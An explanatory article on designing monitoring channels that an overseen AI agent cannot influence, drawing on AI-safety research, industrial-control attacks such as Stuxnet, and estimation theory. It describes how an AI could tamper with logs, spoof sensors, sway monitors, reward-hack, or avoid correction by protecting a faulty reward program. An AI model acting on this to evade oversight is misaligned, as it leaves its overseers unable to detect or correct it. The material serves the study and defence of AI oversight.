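# Independent monitoring channels that a monitored AI system cannot influence

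## What an independent monitoring channel is

People who oversee an AI system seldom observe it directly. They read logs of its actions, the text it wrote while reasoning, its test results, or measurements of the outcome it was assigned to produce. Each of these is a channel through which information about the system reaches its overseers. A monitoring channel is independent if the monitored system can change its readings only by changing the facts they report. This matters most for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps by planning, using tools such as a browser or a mail account, and trying another approach when one fails.

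### The vault and the camera

A thought experiment shows how a channel can go wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that runs the security of a building where a diamond lies on a pedestal. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the building's many sensors and motors, so the AI works them. It considers a large number of action sequences, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted picture people would approve. People can follow some of these sequences step by step. Many are far too complicated for that, and then the picture is all they have to judge by. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a doctored camera, wins the same approval as one that kept the thief out. (The example served to pose a research problem, how to get an AI to report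 what it knows and its overseers cannot see, which Friedl (2026) has since put in formal terms.)

The AI can influence the camera's verdict in four ways.

Tampering means altering the channel or its records directly. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the vault as short computer programs. The vault is a list holding an object called Diamond, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the list's printed description contains the word "Diamond". Some of the programs replace the routine that measures shine, so the reading looks right even though the diamond is gone. Akidau (2026) points out in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* that a compromised agent that writes its own activity log can likewise omit, fabricate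 or alter entries.

Spoofing leaves the channel intact but feeds it a false appearance, as with the fake diamond. Adding instruments of a different kind makes spoofing harder but not impossible. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a variant in which two cameras record the colour of what is in front of them and a pressure plate measures the weight of what is on it. Diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object with a diamond's weight on the plate would produce the readings expected of a real diamond, even though all three instruments are working correctly.

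Training feedback is slower and requires no plan to deceive. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the observed reward, which the system receives. If the reward depends only on the camera's picture, training strengthens any behaviour that produces a good picture, and guarding the diamond earns no more than faking the picture. Reward hacking means getting a high training or test score without doing the intended task.

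OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar early case. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and the system learned from their choices what to aim for. One robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This was spoofing, since the camera was intact, and the robot learned to do it because it was trained on the viewers' judgments. The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the picture to help viewers judge depth, but the robot's reward still depended on how things looked to people watching a video.

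The remaining route is to influence the monitor rather than the camera. A monitor is the person, program or AI model that reads a channel and raises alarms. The system might persuade a human monitor that an odd picture has an innocent explanation, or an AI monitor might collude with the system it watches. Everitt and colleagues offer a milder, related hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes".

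Research on reinforcement learning classifies similar problems differently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes rewriting the reward function (known as wireheading), influencing the users whose feedback trains it, and manipulating its inputs. The doctored camera and the fake diamond would both count as manipulated inputs. For monitoring, it is better to distinguish them, because a locked housing around the camera prevents tampering but does not protect against a fake diamond.

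### Independence and its degrees

A fully independent channel would be closed to all four kinds of influence: the AI system could not edit the channel's records or get a good reading by creating a false appearance, would not learn from the channel's readings in training, and could not sway the monitor.

A channel is also independent only with respect to a particular fact. A pressure plate that nobody can tamper with is an independent channel for the weight on the pedestal, since only a change in weight can change the reading. But it isn't an independent channel for whether the diamond is still there, because a stone of the same weight would give the same reading. Much confusion about whether a sensor is "secure" comes from not stating which fact it is meant to track.

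Probably no real channel is completely beyond an AI's influence, so it makes more sense to ask how hard a channel is to influence. Suppose overseers install extra sensors that the AI never has to predict, and show the readings only to the human judges. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, this could fail if the AI noticed the sensors, guessed their locations from the overseers' past actions, or searched for sensors and tampered with any it found. The post gives no estimate of how likely these failures are. Hidden sensors would still be harder to influence than a visible camera, but how much harder depends on what the AI can find out.

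A channel may also be protected from one party's influence but not from another's. Out-of-band monitoring runs on equipment, accounts and networks separate from those the monitored system uses, so the infrastructure records what an agent does without the agent's help. Akidau calls this the only reliable foundation for accountability, but adds that it protects against the agent and not against a compromised platform operator.

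Overseers can lose independence by acting on what they learn. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes "silent monitoring" for tests of AI agents, in which the monitor collects its observations through a one-way channel, never queries the agent, never changes its inputs or rewards, and writes nothing to storage the agent can reach. The drawback is that the findings do not directly correct the agent's behaviour. A developer who keeps a channel out of the reward may still let some influence back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that reading models' written reasoning to find and fix loopholes in training could put a kind of evolutionary pressure on that reasoning over many training runs.

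Some research assumes that the monitoring channel is independent. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), for example, assumes that attackers cannot delete or modify recorded events and treats tampering with the records as out of scope. This is a fair way to study one problem at a time, but the results apply only where someone has actually secured the records.

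### Coverage and informativeness

An independent channel is of little use if it has poor coverage, meaning that it picks up little of the relevant activity. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Signatures and chained entries protect the agent's log by making later changes detectable, but they cannot reveal an email that the agent never logged. A log can therefore have what Zhao calls integrity (its entries are unaltered) without completeness (no entries are missing). To look for missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of the mail gateway through which every external email must pass. The gateway log also has gaps, because it records only email.

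Informativeness is how much a reading reveals about what the system is doing and why. An electricity meter on a data centre's supply would be very hard for a model to corrupt, but its readings would show how hard the machines were working and very little about what they were working on. A model's written reasoning is much more informative but easier to corrupt, because the model itself produces it. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in their reward, or manipulate data to get a result, often say so plainly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

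How informative a channel is also depends on who or what reads it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. They note that checking logs for past errors works only if the people or programs checking them can identify what happened. Few channels on an AI system are as easy to read as their example of a monitoring device, a car's speedometer, which gives one number on a scale every driver understands.

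### Where the information comes from

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that AI systems' logs, written reasoning and internal data make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Overseers get most of their evidence about these systems from five sources.

Actions and logs cover the tools the system called, the network requests it made, and the messages it sent to people or other agents. How independent a log is depends mainly on who writes it and who can change it afterwards. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

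The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks, today's models have to use this text as working memory, so at least some of their reasoning must appear there, though other relevant reasoning may not. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's relevant behaviour from what the monitor can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures for two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage.

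Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from them, such as whether the model is treating a statement as true. Activations are attractive for monitoring because they aren't produced for a reader. But the model still produces them, and further training can change them.

Evaluations are tests that developers or outside bodies run on a model, often before release. They let overseers choose the situation, including ones too rare or dangerous to wait for. Their particular weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its results don't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

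Outcome measurements record the state of the world the system acts on, such as whether the money is in the account, whether the new software works, or whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Overseers can rarely observe the outcome itself. In an example from Roger and colleagues, nobody can check that a piece of code always behaves as intended, so overseers check that it passes a set of test cases, and a model forces those tests to pass instead of writing working code. Roger and colleagues call it measurement tampering when an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The term includes spoofing as well as tampering in the narrow sense.

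*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts. It rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal at present. It finds that watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight but is not sufficient, and that methods that read a model's internals are promising but immature. The institute's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes existing techniques as largely working well for today's systems, but warns that they depend on properties, such as reasoning in readable text, that later systems may not have.

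### How often a monitor is wrong

Monitors make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Both matter because harmful cases are usually rare. Suppose an agent carries out a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of each alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful when the model can easily try again. Lu likewise accepts more false alarms in selected high-risk tests than would be tolerable in a service in daily use.

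A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes may also greatly understate how often a monitor would miss the actions of a system that is trying to evade it. Korbak and colleagues suggest that most of the risk might come from such evasion.

The same caution applies to adding monitors. Two monitors that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated. But if both read the same log and the agent has altered it, the second adds nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Lu points out that supervisors on a panel may all rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not establish safety.

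### The question

Overseers must decide whether at least one channel has to be beyond the monitored system's influence, or whether they can rely on channels that the system could influence but, as far as anyone can tell, does not. This has become a practical question since the 2026 incidents in which agents under test got past the limits set for them. A channel the system cannot influence may reveal too little to act on, while one it can influence may reveal a great deal, but only as long as the system leaves it alone. Overseers therefore need some way of knowing that it has. If their evidence for this comes through the same channel, the system could have altered that evidence too.

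## Spoofed sensors and backup instruments in other fields

Plant operators, navigators, weapons inspectors and intelligence analysts have depended on instruments or informants that an adversary may be able to influence since long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent. Some of the deceptions they faced later came to light, and engineers have worked out the strengths and limits of some defences mathematically.

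### Deceptions that came to light

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Physical authentication of control systems* (2015) describes two versions, one that raised the pressure in the centrifuges and a later one that spun them erratically. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the worm recorded the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack and replayed them in a loop while the attack ran. This tampering with the readings in transit deceived both the plant's alarm software and its control room staff, because both relied on the same values.

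A pressure or speed gauge that sent its readings by a separate route would have contradicted the screens. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who visit the plant to check that Iran does not divert uranium to weapons, counted the centrifuges themselves. Their counts indicated that Iran took roughly a thousand out of service around the start of 2010. The worm could not alter those counts, but they did not show why the machines had failed. The explanation came after a Belarusian antivirus company examined computers in Iran that kept restarting and found the worm in June 2010.

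In the Triton intrusion of 2017, attackers compromised the backup safety equipment at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had one control system to run the process and a separate set of safety controllers to shut it down if pressures or temperatures became dangerous. The intruders got into a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there installed malware that could rewrite the controllers' instructions. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left the switches in the position that allowed it.

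The intruders revealed themselves, apparently by accident. Each safety controller ran its program on redundant processors and compared them. In August 2017 a comparison failed, the controllers shut the plant down, and the owner called in investigators. An earlier shutdown in June had looked like an equipment fault. The safety controllers had a different purpose and separate hardware from the ordinary control system, but they were not independent of it because both could be reached over the network.

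Satellite navigation can be spoofed because a receiver works out its position from very faint radio signals, and civilian receivers have mostly had no way to check who sent them. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. Their counterfeit signals gradually displaced the real ones, and the yacht turned off its course without any alarm sounding, while the electronic chart showed it sailing straight ahead. In June 2017 more than 20 ships in the Black Sea received positions that put them at an airport on land. Their crews could tell that these were wrong by looking outside, but this check would not have helped the yacht's crew, because the yacht's false position was also at sea.

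An aircraft's inertial reference system serves as a backup to satellite navigation. It calculates position from its own measurements of acceleration and rotation and needs no outside signal. Its errors grow with time, however, so on many aircraft the satellite receiver corrects it. This makes it more accurate in normal use but also exposes it to spoofed satellite signals. From 2023, crews flying over parts of the Middle East reported that false satellite positions had corrupted the inertial system, and some had to ask air traffic controllers which way to steer.

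An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, falsely told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on his account without letting American officers question him, and a US defence agency circulated almost a hundred reports that looked like corroboration but repeated his story. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that several sources had described the laboratories. A presidential commission later found that nearly all the information had come from Curveball, and that American intelligence had already labelled one of the other sources a fabricator.

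Satellite photographs provided an independent check on Curveball's claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had described trucks driving through a particular site, but the photographs showed a wall across their route. Analysts dismissed the wall as a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to mislead satellites. Search teams established only after the invasion that the wall was real and that the laboratories did not exist. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

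### Denial and deception

Intelligence services distinguish two ways an adversary can defeat collection. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) defines denial as activity that impairs or blocks the collection of intelligence, and deception as the introduction of false, misleading or "even true but tailored information" to influence judgments. Overseers may notice the gap that denial leaves, but deception gives them a reading they may have no reason to doubt. An AI agent practises denial if it acts where no log records it, and deception if it edits the log.

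Bruce describes a deception that failed because the adversary had to keep it up for so long. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts outside Moscow, near Chekhov and Sharapovo, and disguised them as research facilities. The sites looked like research facilities in satellite photographs. In the early 1980s, a US Air Force group worked out their real purpose by comparing ten years of photographs for anomalies and changes. A disguise that is convincing in one photograph may not fit everything the adversary does at the site over a decade.

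Suspicion can also go too far. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that Soviet deception was everywhere, and the agency spent years doubting Yuri Nosenko, a defector who seemed genuine. Bruce reports that these false alarms left many CIA officers unwilling to look for deception, even when the White House pressed them to in the 1980s. The analysts in Curveball's case made a related mistake when they dismissed the wall as deception, since people who can explain away contrary evidence like this can keep almost any belief.

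These cases show that each of these failures is possible, including the loss of a backup that its owners believed to be separate, but they cannot show how often deception succeeds or how well backup instruments work on average. A deception enters the record only after something exposes it, such as a broken machine, a plant shutdown or an invasion, so the record leaves out undiscovered replays and false sources. It also leaves out intruders who gave up because a separate gauge would have exposed them.

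### Checking meters against one another

The usual defence against a bad instrument is to have several and see whether they agree. The control centre of a power grid does this continuously. It cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it collects readings from meters around the network and estimates the grid's state from them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed this check in a simplified, linear model of the grid:

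z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities that make up the state, z is the list of meter readings, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of known numbers, fixed by the layout and electrical properties of the lines, that converts any state into the readings it should produce. There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre can check the readings against one another. It finds x̂, the state that best fits the readings, and computes the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ would produce. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

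Suppose an attacker adds false data a to the readings, and a has the form Hc for some list of numbers c. These are exactly the changes in the readings that would appear if the state had really changed by c. The best-fitting state therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the residual from before the attack. If the true readings pass the check, the false ones pass too.

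Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and read 101 and 99. The best estimate is their average, 100, and the residuals (each reading minus the estimate) are +1 and −1. An attacker who adds 5 to the first meter alone produces readings of 106 and 99, an estimate of 102.5, and residuals of +3.5 and −3.5, which may well raise an alarm. If the attacker adds 5 to both meters, they read 106 and 104. The estimate is now 105, which is wrong by 5, but the residuals are still +1 and −1. The check misses this error because it only detects disagreement between the meters, and adding the same amount to both doesn't change how much they disagree.

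Liu and colleagues point out that the attack is demanding, because the attacker has to know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and has to alter real meters or their messages. They also proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, control of any m − n + 1 meters always allows some undetectable attack. For the two meters above, that number is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, or both meters. In a large grid, an attacker who can choose which meters to corrupt may need far fewer, because only a few meters may respond to any one quantity. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, corrupting 10 was enough in most cases to give one chosen quantity a false value.

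Protecting enough meters prevents this attack. If the attacker cannot alter one of the two meters in the example, shifting the other by 5 makes their readings disagree. In a full grid, the defender needs to protect a set of meters whose readings would determine the whole state on their own. Any false data of the form Hc would then have to change at least one protected reading, which the attacker cannot do.

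False readings can also go unnoticed when they stay within a single sensor's normal variation. In *Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support*, Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on recorded attacks from a water-treatment test plant. In 12 of the 36 attacks, the readings stayed within three standard deviations of their recent average throughout. The detectors were compared by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. The best neural-network detector scored 93.0% on all the attacks but only 78.6% on those 12. Their own method, which also looks for irregularities in how a sensor rounds its values, scored 84.3% on the 12. That is a small sample from one plant, and the attackers were not trying to evade this method.

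### Sensors with different weaknesses

An attacker will find it harder to shift several sensors' readings together if the sensors work on different physical principles. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2020) compares two sensors found in most smartphones: the gyroscope, which measures how fast the phone is turning, and the magnetometer, which works as a compass. Sound at the right pitch can falsify a gyroscope's readings, and a magnetic coil can falsify a magnetometer's, but neither attack affects the other sensor. Turning the phone changes both sensors' readings in geometrically related ways, so software can check whether the gyroscope's turning rate fits the magnetometer's change of heading.

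The team first trained a program to recognise abnormal output from one sensor. It could detect crude interference but not a replay of genuine earlier readings, because nothing in them was abnormal. Comparing the gyroscope with the compass can expose a replay, since the compass would not show the turn in the replayed gyroscope data. The comparison has to tolerate noise from two sensors instead of one, and it fails if the attacker controls both.

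This defence depends on knowing what each sensor is vulnerable to, but manufacturers' tests usually check only whether a sensor is accurate in the conditions it was designed for. *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends sensors many unexpected sounds, laser beams and electromagnetic signals, and uses any unusual responses to choose the next signals. It found 46 vulnerabilities in 13 sensors of nine types, including six that nobody had disclosed before. Researchers had previously found such weaknesses by hand, through long trial and error. A sensor that looks independent may therefore be vulnerable to a signal that nobody has tested.

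### How many sensors can be false

Overseers often know that some of their sensors may be corrupted but not which ones. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors a system can have before its true state becomes impossible to recover, with no limit on the size of the false readings. No system with p sensors can tolerate p/2 or more corrupted ones, but almost all systems of the kind they studied can tolerate any smaller number.

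With five thermometers in one room, all accurate unless corrupted, overseers can identify the true temperature if fewer than half, meaning at most two, are corrupted. If the room is at 20 degrees and two corrupted thermometers read 30, the other three still read 20 and form a majority. If three may be corrupted, readings of 20, 20, 30, 30 and 30 could mean that the room is at 30 degrees and two readings are false, or that it is at 20 degrees and three are false. Both explanations fit everything the overseers can see, so no calculation can choose between them. With four thermometers the limit is one, because two corrupted thermometers could produce a two-against-two tie.

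This limit applies to recovering the true value. Detecting that something is wrong is easier. If four of the five thermometers falsely read 30 and the fifth reads 20, a vote would give the wrong temperature, but the disagreement still reveals an attack. If the overseers also know that the attacker cannot reach the fifth thermometer, they can rely on its reading and ignore the other four. Without knowing which sensors are honest, they could not recover the temperature even from four honest thermometers if four others were corrupted.

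According to Fawzi and colleagues, a system can withstand q corrupted sensors if and only if any difference between two possible states shows up, over time, on more than 2q sensors. If only three of the five thermometers are in the room that matters, a change there appears on just those three, so the system can withstand only one false reading about that room. Finding the largest q that a large system can withstand is computationally hard. The theorem also assumes that the equations governing the system are known and linear, and that the attacker corrupts the same set of sensors throughout the measurements.

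### A secret signal in the controls

Replay attacks like the one Stuxnet used call for a different defence, because a recording of normal operation is consistent in every respect except its date. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares these attacks to playing old security video during a break-in. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, shows that under common methods of control, an ordinary detector eventually becomes no more likely to raise an alarm during a replay than during normal operation.

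Yaghooti (2021) credits Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli with the first model of these attacks on control systems and with a countermeasure, physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, and the equipment's response should leave traces of that signal in the sensor readings shortly afterwards. For example, if a controller turns a heater slightly up or down each minute according to a secret coin toss, live temperature readings will follow the tosses, but a recording from last week will match them only by chance.

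*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. At each step the detector takes the new reading and subtracts what the previous reading and the latest command, including its secret part, should have produced:

r = (new reading) − A × (previous reading) − B × (command + secret signal)

A and B are known numbers that describe how the equipment behaves. In normal operation the terms cancel and r contains only random noise. During a replay both readings come from the recording, so they don't cancel the current secret signal. The signal remains in r, and the detector can find it by checking whether r and the signal vary together.

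The watermark makes the equipment run less well, because the controller deliberately gives slightly wrong commands. A larger watermark is easier to find in the readings but reduces performance more. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues examined watermarks that raised a standard measure of control cost by 10% to 100%. They compare the watermark to the one-time random number that a computer sends as a challenge in a login protocol, where a correct answer proves that the reply is fresh.

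Watermarking depends on keeping the watermark secret. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, proved that the standard detector cannot catch an adversary who has learned the watermark exactly. Watermarking also fails against some attackers who know the system's equations well enough to subtract the effects of their own interference. To catch them, Weerakkody and colleagues propose adding a subsystem whose behaviour keeps changing in a way that only the defender can predict. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the changes in advance substantially altered the water levels while remaining hidden, but one who knew only the general range of the changes was easy to detect.

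Recent work extends watermarking to equipment that is hard or impossible to model with simple equations. *DynaMark* (2025) adapts it to the controllers of industrial machine tools. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) provides a design method for nonlinear systems, since methods for linear systems do not easily carry over to them. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies watermarking to machines that steer by camera. A learned model predicts how the picture should change in response to each command, and the detector checks the images for the secret signal's effect. This could expose looped video, but the detector is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

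### Seals and unattended instruments

Nuclear inspectors have a harder problem than plant engineers, because the party they are checking owns the building, supplies the electricity and is alone with the instruments most of the time. IAEA inspectors cannot be at every site all the time, so they leave seals and automatic instruments behind.

A seal of this kind is meant to show whether a container has been opened, not to keep it shut. The agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Before issuing one, staff photograph the random scratches on its inner surface. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. To replace the seal with a copy undetected, someone would have to reproduce marks that the closed cap hides. Staff can't make the comparison until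 the seal comes back, but the agency also uses electronic and fibre-optic seals that inspectors can check on the spot.

Cameras and radiation detectors record what happens between visits. Their housings show whether anyone has opened them, and the devices cryptographically sign their data so that later changes can be detected. These precautions do not stop spoofing. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of an attacker who heats the air around a temperature sensor. The sensor's reading would be correctly signed but wrong about the room.

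The IAEA therefore combines methods. Its safeguards glossary describes a dual system in which two devices cover each plausible way of removing material, work independently, and share no way of failing or being tampered with. A seal and a camera can meet this standard, but two cameras on the same power supply would not. The devices supplement the inspectors' own counts and measurements of the nuclear material. A broken seal or a dark camera does not prove that anyone took anything, but it means the agency has to measure the material again, without relying on the lost record.

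### What these defences assume

Nearly all of these methods need a model of what genuine readings should look like. The grid operator uses the matrix H, the smartphone method uses the geometry of rotation, and the watermark detector uses a model of how the equipment responds to a command. Most of these models come from physics, and they stay the same whatever the adversary wants, which may not be true of any model of an AI system's behaviour. Where the equations are only approximate, the defender has to allow a margin for ordinary error, and false readings within that margin can go undetected.

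They also need a limit on how much the adversary can corrupt. The result for five thermometers holds if at most two give false readings, but the theorem doesn't establish that condition, which has to be justified by facts about wiring, access and design. Five thermometers that report through one computer are open to a common-cause failure, since an attacker who controls the computer can falsify all five readings at once.

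Many of the defences rely on something the adversary does not know, such as the watermark, the scratches inside a seal or the layout of the grid. These secrets can leak, and they protect only against an adversary without access to the place where the defender keeps them. Stuxnet had taken over the controllers, so it would have had access to a watermark generated and checked inside them. To expose the replay, separate equipment would have had to add the secret signal after the commands left the controllers and check for it in readings that did not pass back through them.

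## What theory says about corrupted measurements

The proofs about meters and thermometers assume an outside attacker. But an AI system that learns from a measurement may itself be the attacker, since corrupting the measurement can be the easiest way to get a good reading. Researchers have studied mathematically when such a system could still learn what people want, when its training gives it a reason to interfere with the measurement, and whether anyone could tell that a good reading had the wrong cause.

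### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that moves among a finite set of states. Each state s has a true (intended) reward R(s), a number from 0 to 1. The agent receives only the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

The corruption function C leaves the true reward unchanged in states where the channel is sound. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C turns every true reward into 1. The definition covers flawed scoring as well as tampering. In one case of flawed scoring, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

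Regret measures an agent's failure as the difference between the true reward it collects and what the best possible strategy would have collected. Suppose a robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower, and observes a reward of 1 for both. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, and in another the values are reversed. If the robot bakes for 70 of 100 steps and showers for the rest, its regret is 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. Whatever it does, its regret in the two worlds adds up to 100, so it is at least 50 in one of them.

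The general proof pairs every world with a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and it loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. Therefore, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

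Corrupted rewards can still mislead an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence instead of simply maximising it. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that weighs all the possible worlds and tries to maximise the true reward. Even in easy environments where good states are plentiful and only two states are corrupt, the agent's regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this limit is 0.99, and the maximum possible regret is 1. More careful reasoning does not help because the agent has no data that would show which states are corrupt.

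### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so if a corrupted reward reads high, the agent has no other observation to check it against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state while in a different one. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

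They assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that a corrupt state may falsify every report the agent receives there, whichever state the report is about. The agent can then learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe its reward from at least one state known to be safe from corruption, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

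One report from a safe state is enough because the agent can believe it. Without a safe state, the agent takes a majority vote. Suppose that the robot can receive reports about the shower's reward from the kitchen, the hall and the shower itself, and that at most one of these is corrupt. Three reports are enough for a vote because three is more than twice the number that can be corrupt. If the kitchen and the hall report 0 and the shower reports 1, the true reward is 0. If the hall could not report, the robot would have one report of 0 and one of 1, and could not tell which was right. Two matching reports would still be enough, because at least one of them must be correct.

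In the theorem the learner is the agent, but overseers trying to find out what an agent has done face the same problem. The model leaves out some of the difficulties AI agents pose, because it assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state never changes. Everitt and colleagues list as open questions what happens if the signal about the current state is also corrupt, or if the agent's actions can alter the corruption. Any fixed q is hard to justify if the agent can corrupt more channels whenever it chooses.

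Where nobody can supply enough reports about the rewards, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests quantilisation. Instead of maximising observed reward, the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. In environments with enough good states, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret per step is at most about 0.06. In a test on a small grid with one corrupt tile, an ordinary learner spent nearly all its time on that tile, with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of about 0.01. One version of the randomising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 when the grid had four good tiles, but only 0.05 when it had one. The method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones, but a capable agent may find many ways to produce a false reading.

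### What training gives a system reason to do

In their 2019 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse motives. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, circles are everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its observed reward. The agent can gain by influencing an item only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision through that item to a reward. Even then, the diagram alone does not establish that the agent would gain.

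The paper's running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward starts with a faulty setting that rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the program to reward both and then collects both.

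One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward program, so that it gains nothing from a more generous program later. But if the agent foresees that a corrected program would change its behavior, it has a reason to protect the faulty one, and in the example it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though the current program will govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid correction and ends up gathering diamonds. Both results assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's choices. That assumption fails if others can read the program, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

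The same reasoning applies to a monitoring channel. If an agent's reward depends on its log, its actions can affect the reward through the log, so it may gain by falsifying the log. Calculating the reward without the log removes that path but may leave another. If people read the log and shut the agent down when they see something wrong, and shutdown reduces its reward, the agent can still gain from a log that shows nothing wrong.

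Some feedback has to reach a system if it is to learn at all. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to use feedback that the agent can corrupt. Normally an agent acts and a supervisor scores that action, so an action that inflates the score benefits from its own tampering. In decoupled approval, the agent asks about a different action from the one it takes:

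1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action.
3. It carries out one of them and submits the other to the supervisor as a query.
4. The supervisor scores the query, taking its long-term consequences into account. The action just carried out may corrupt this score before the agent receives it.
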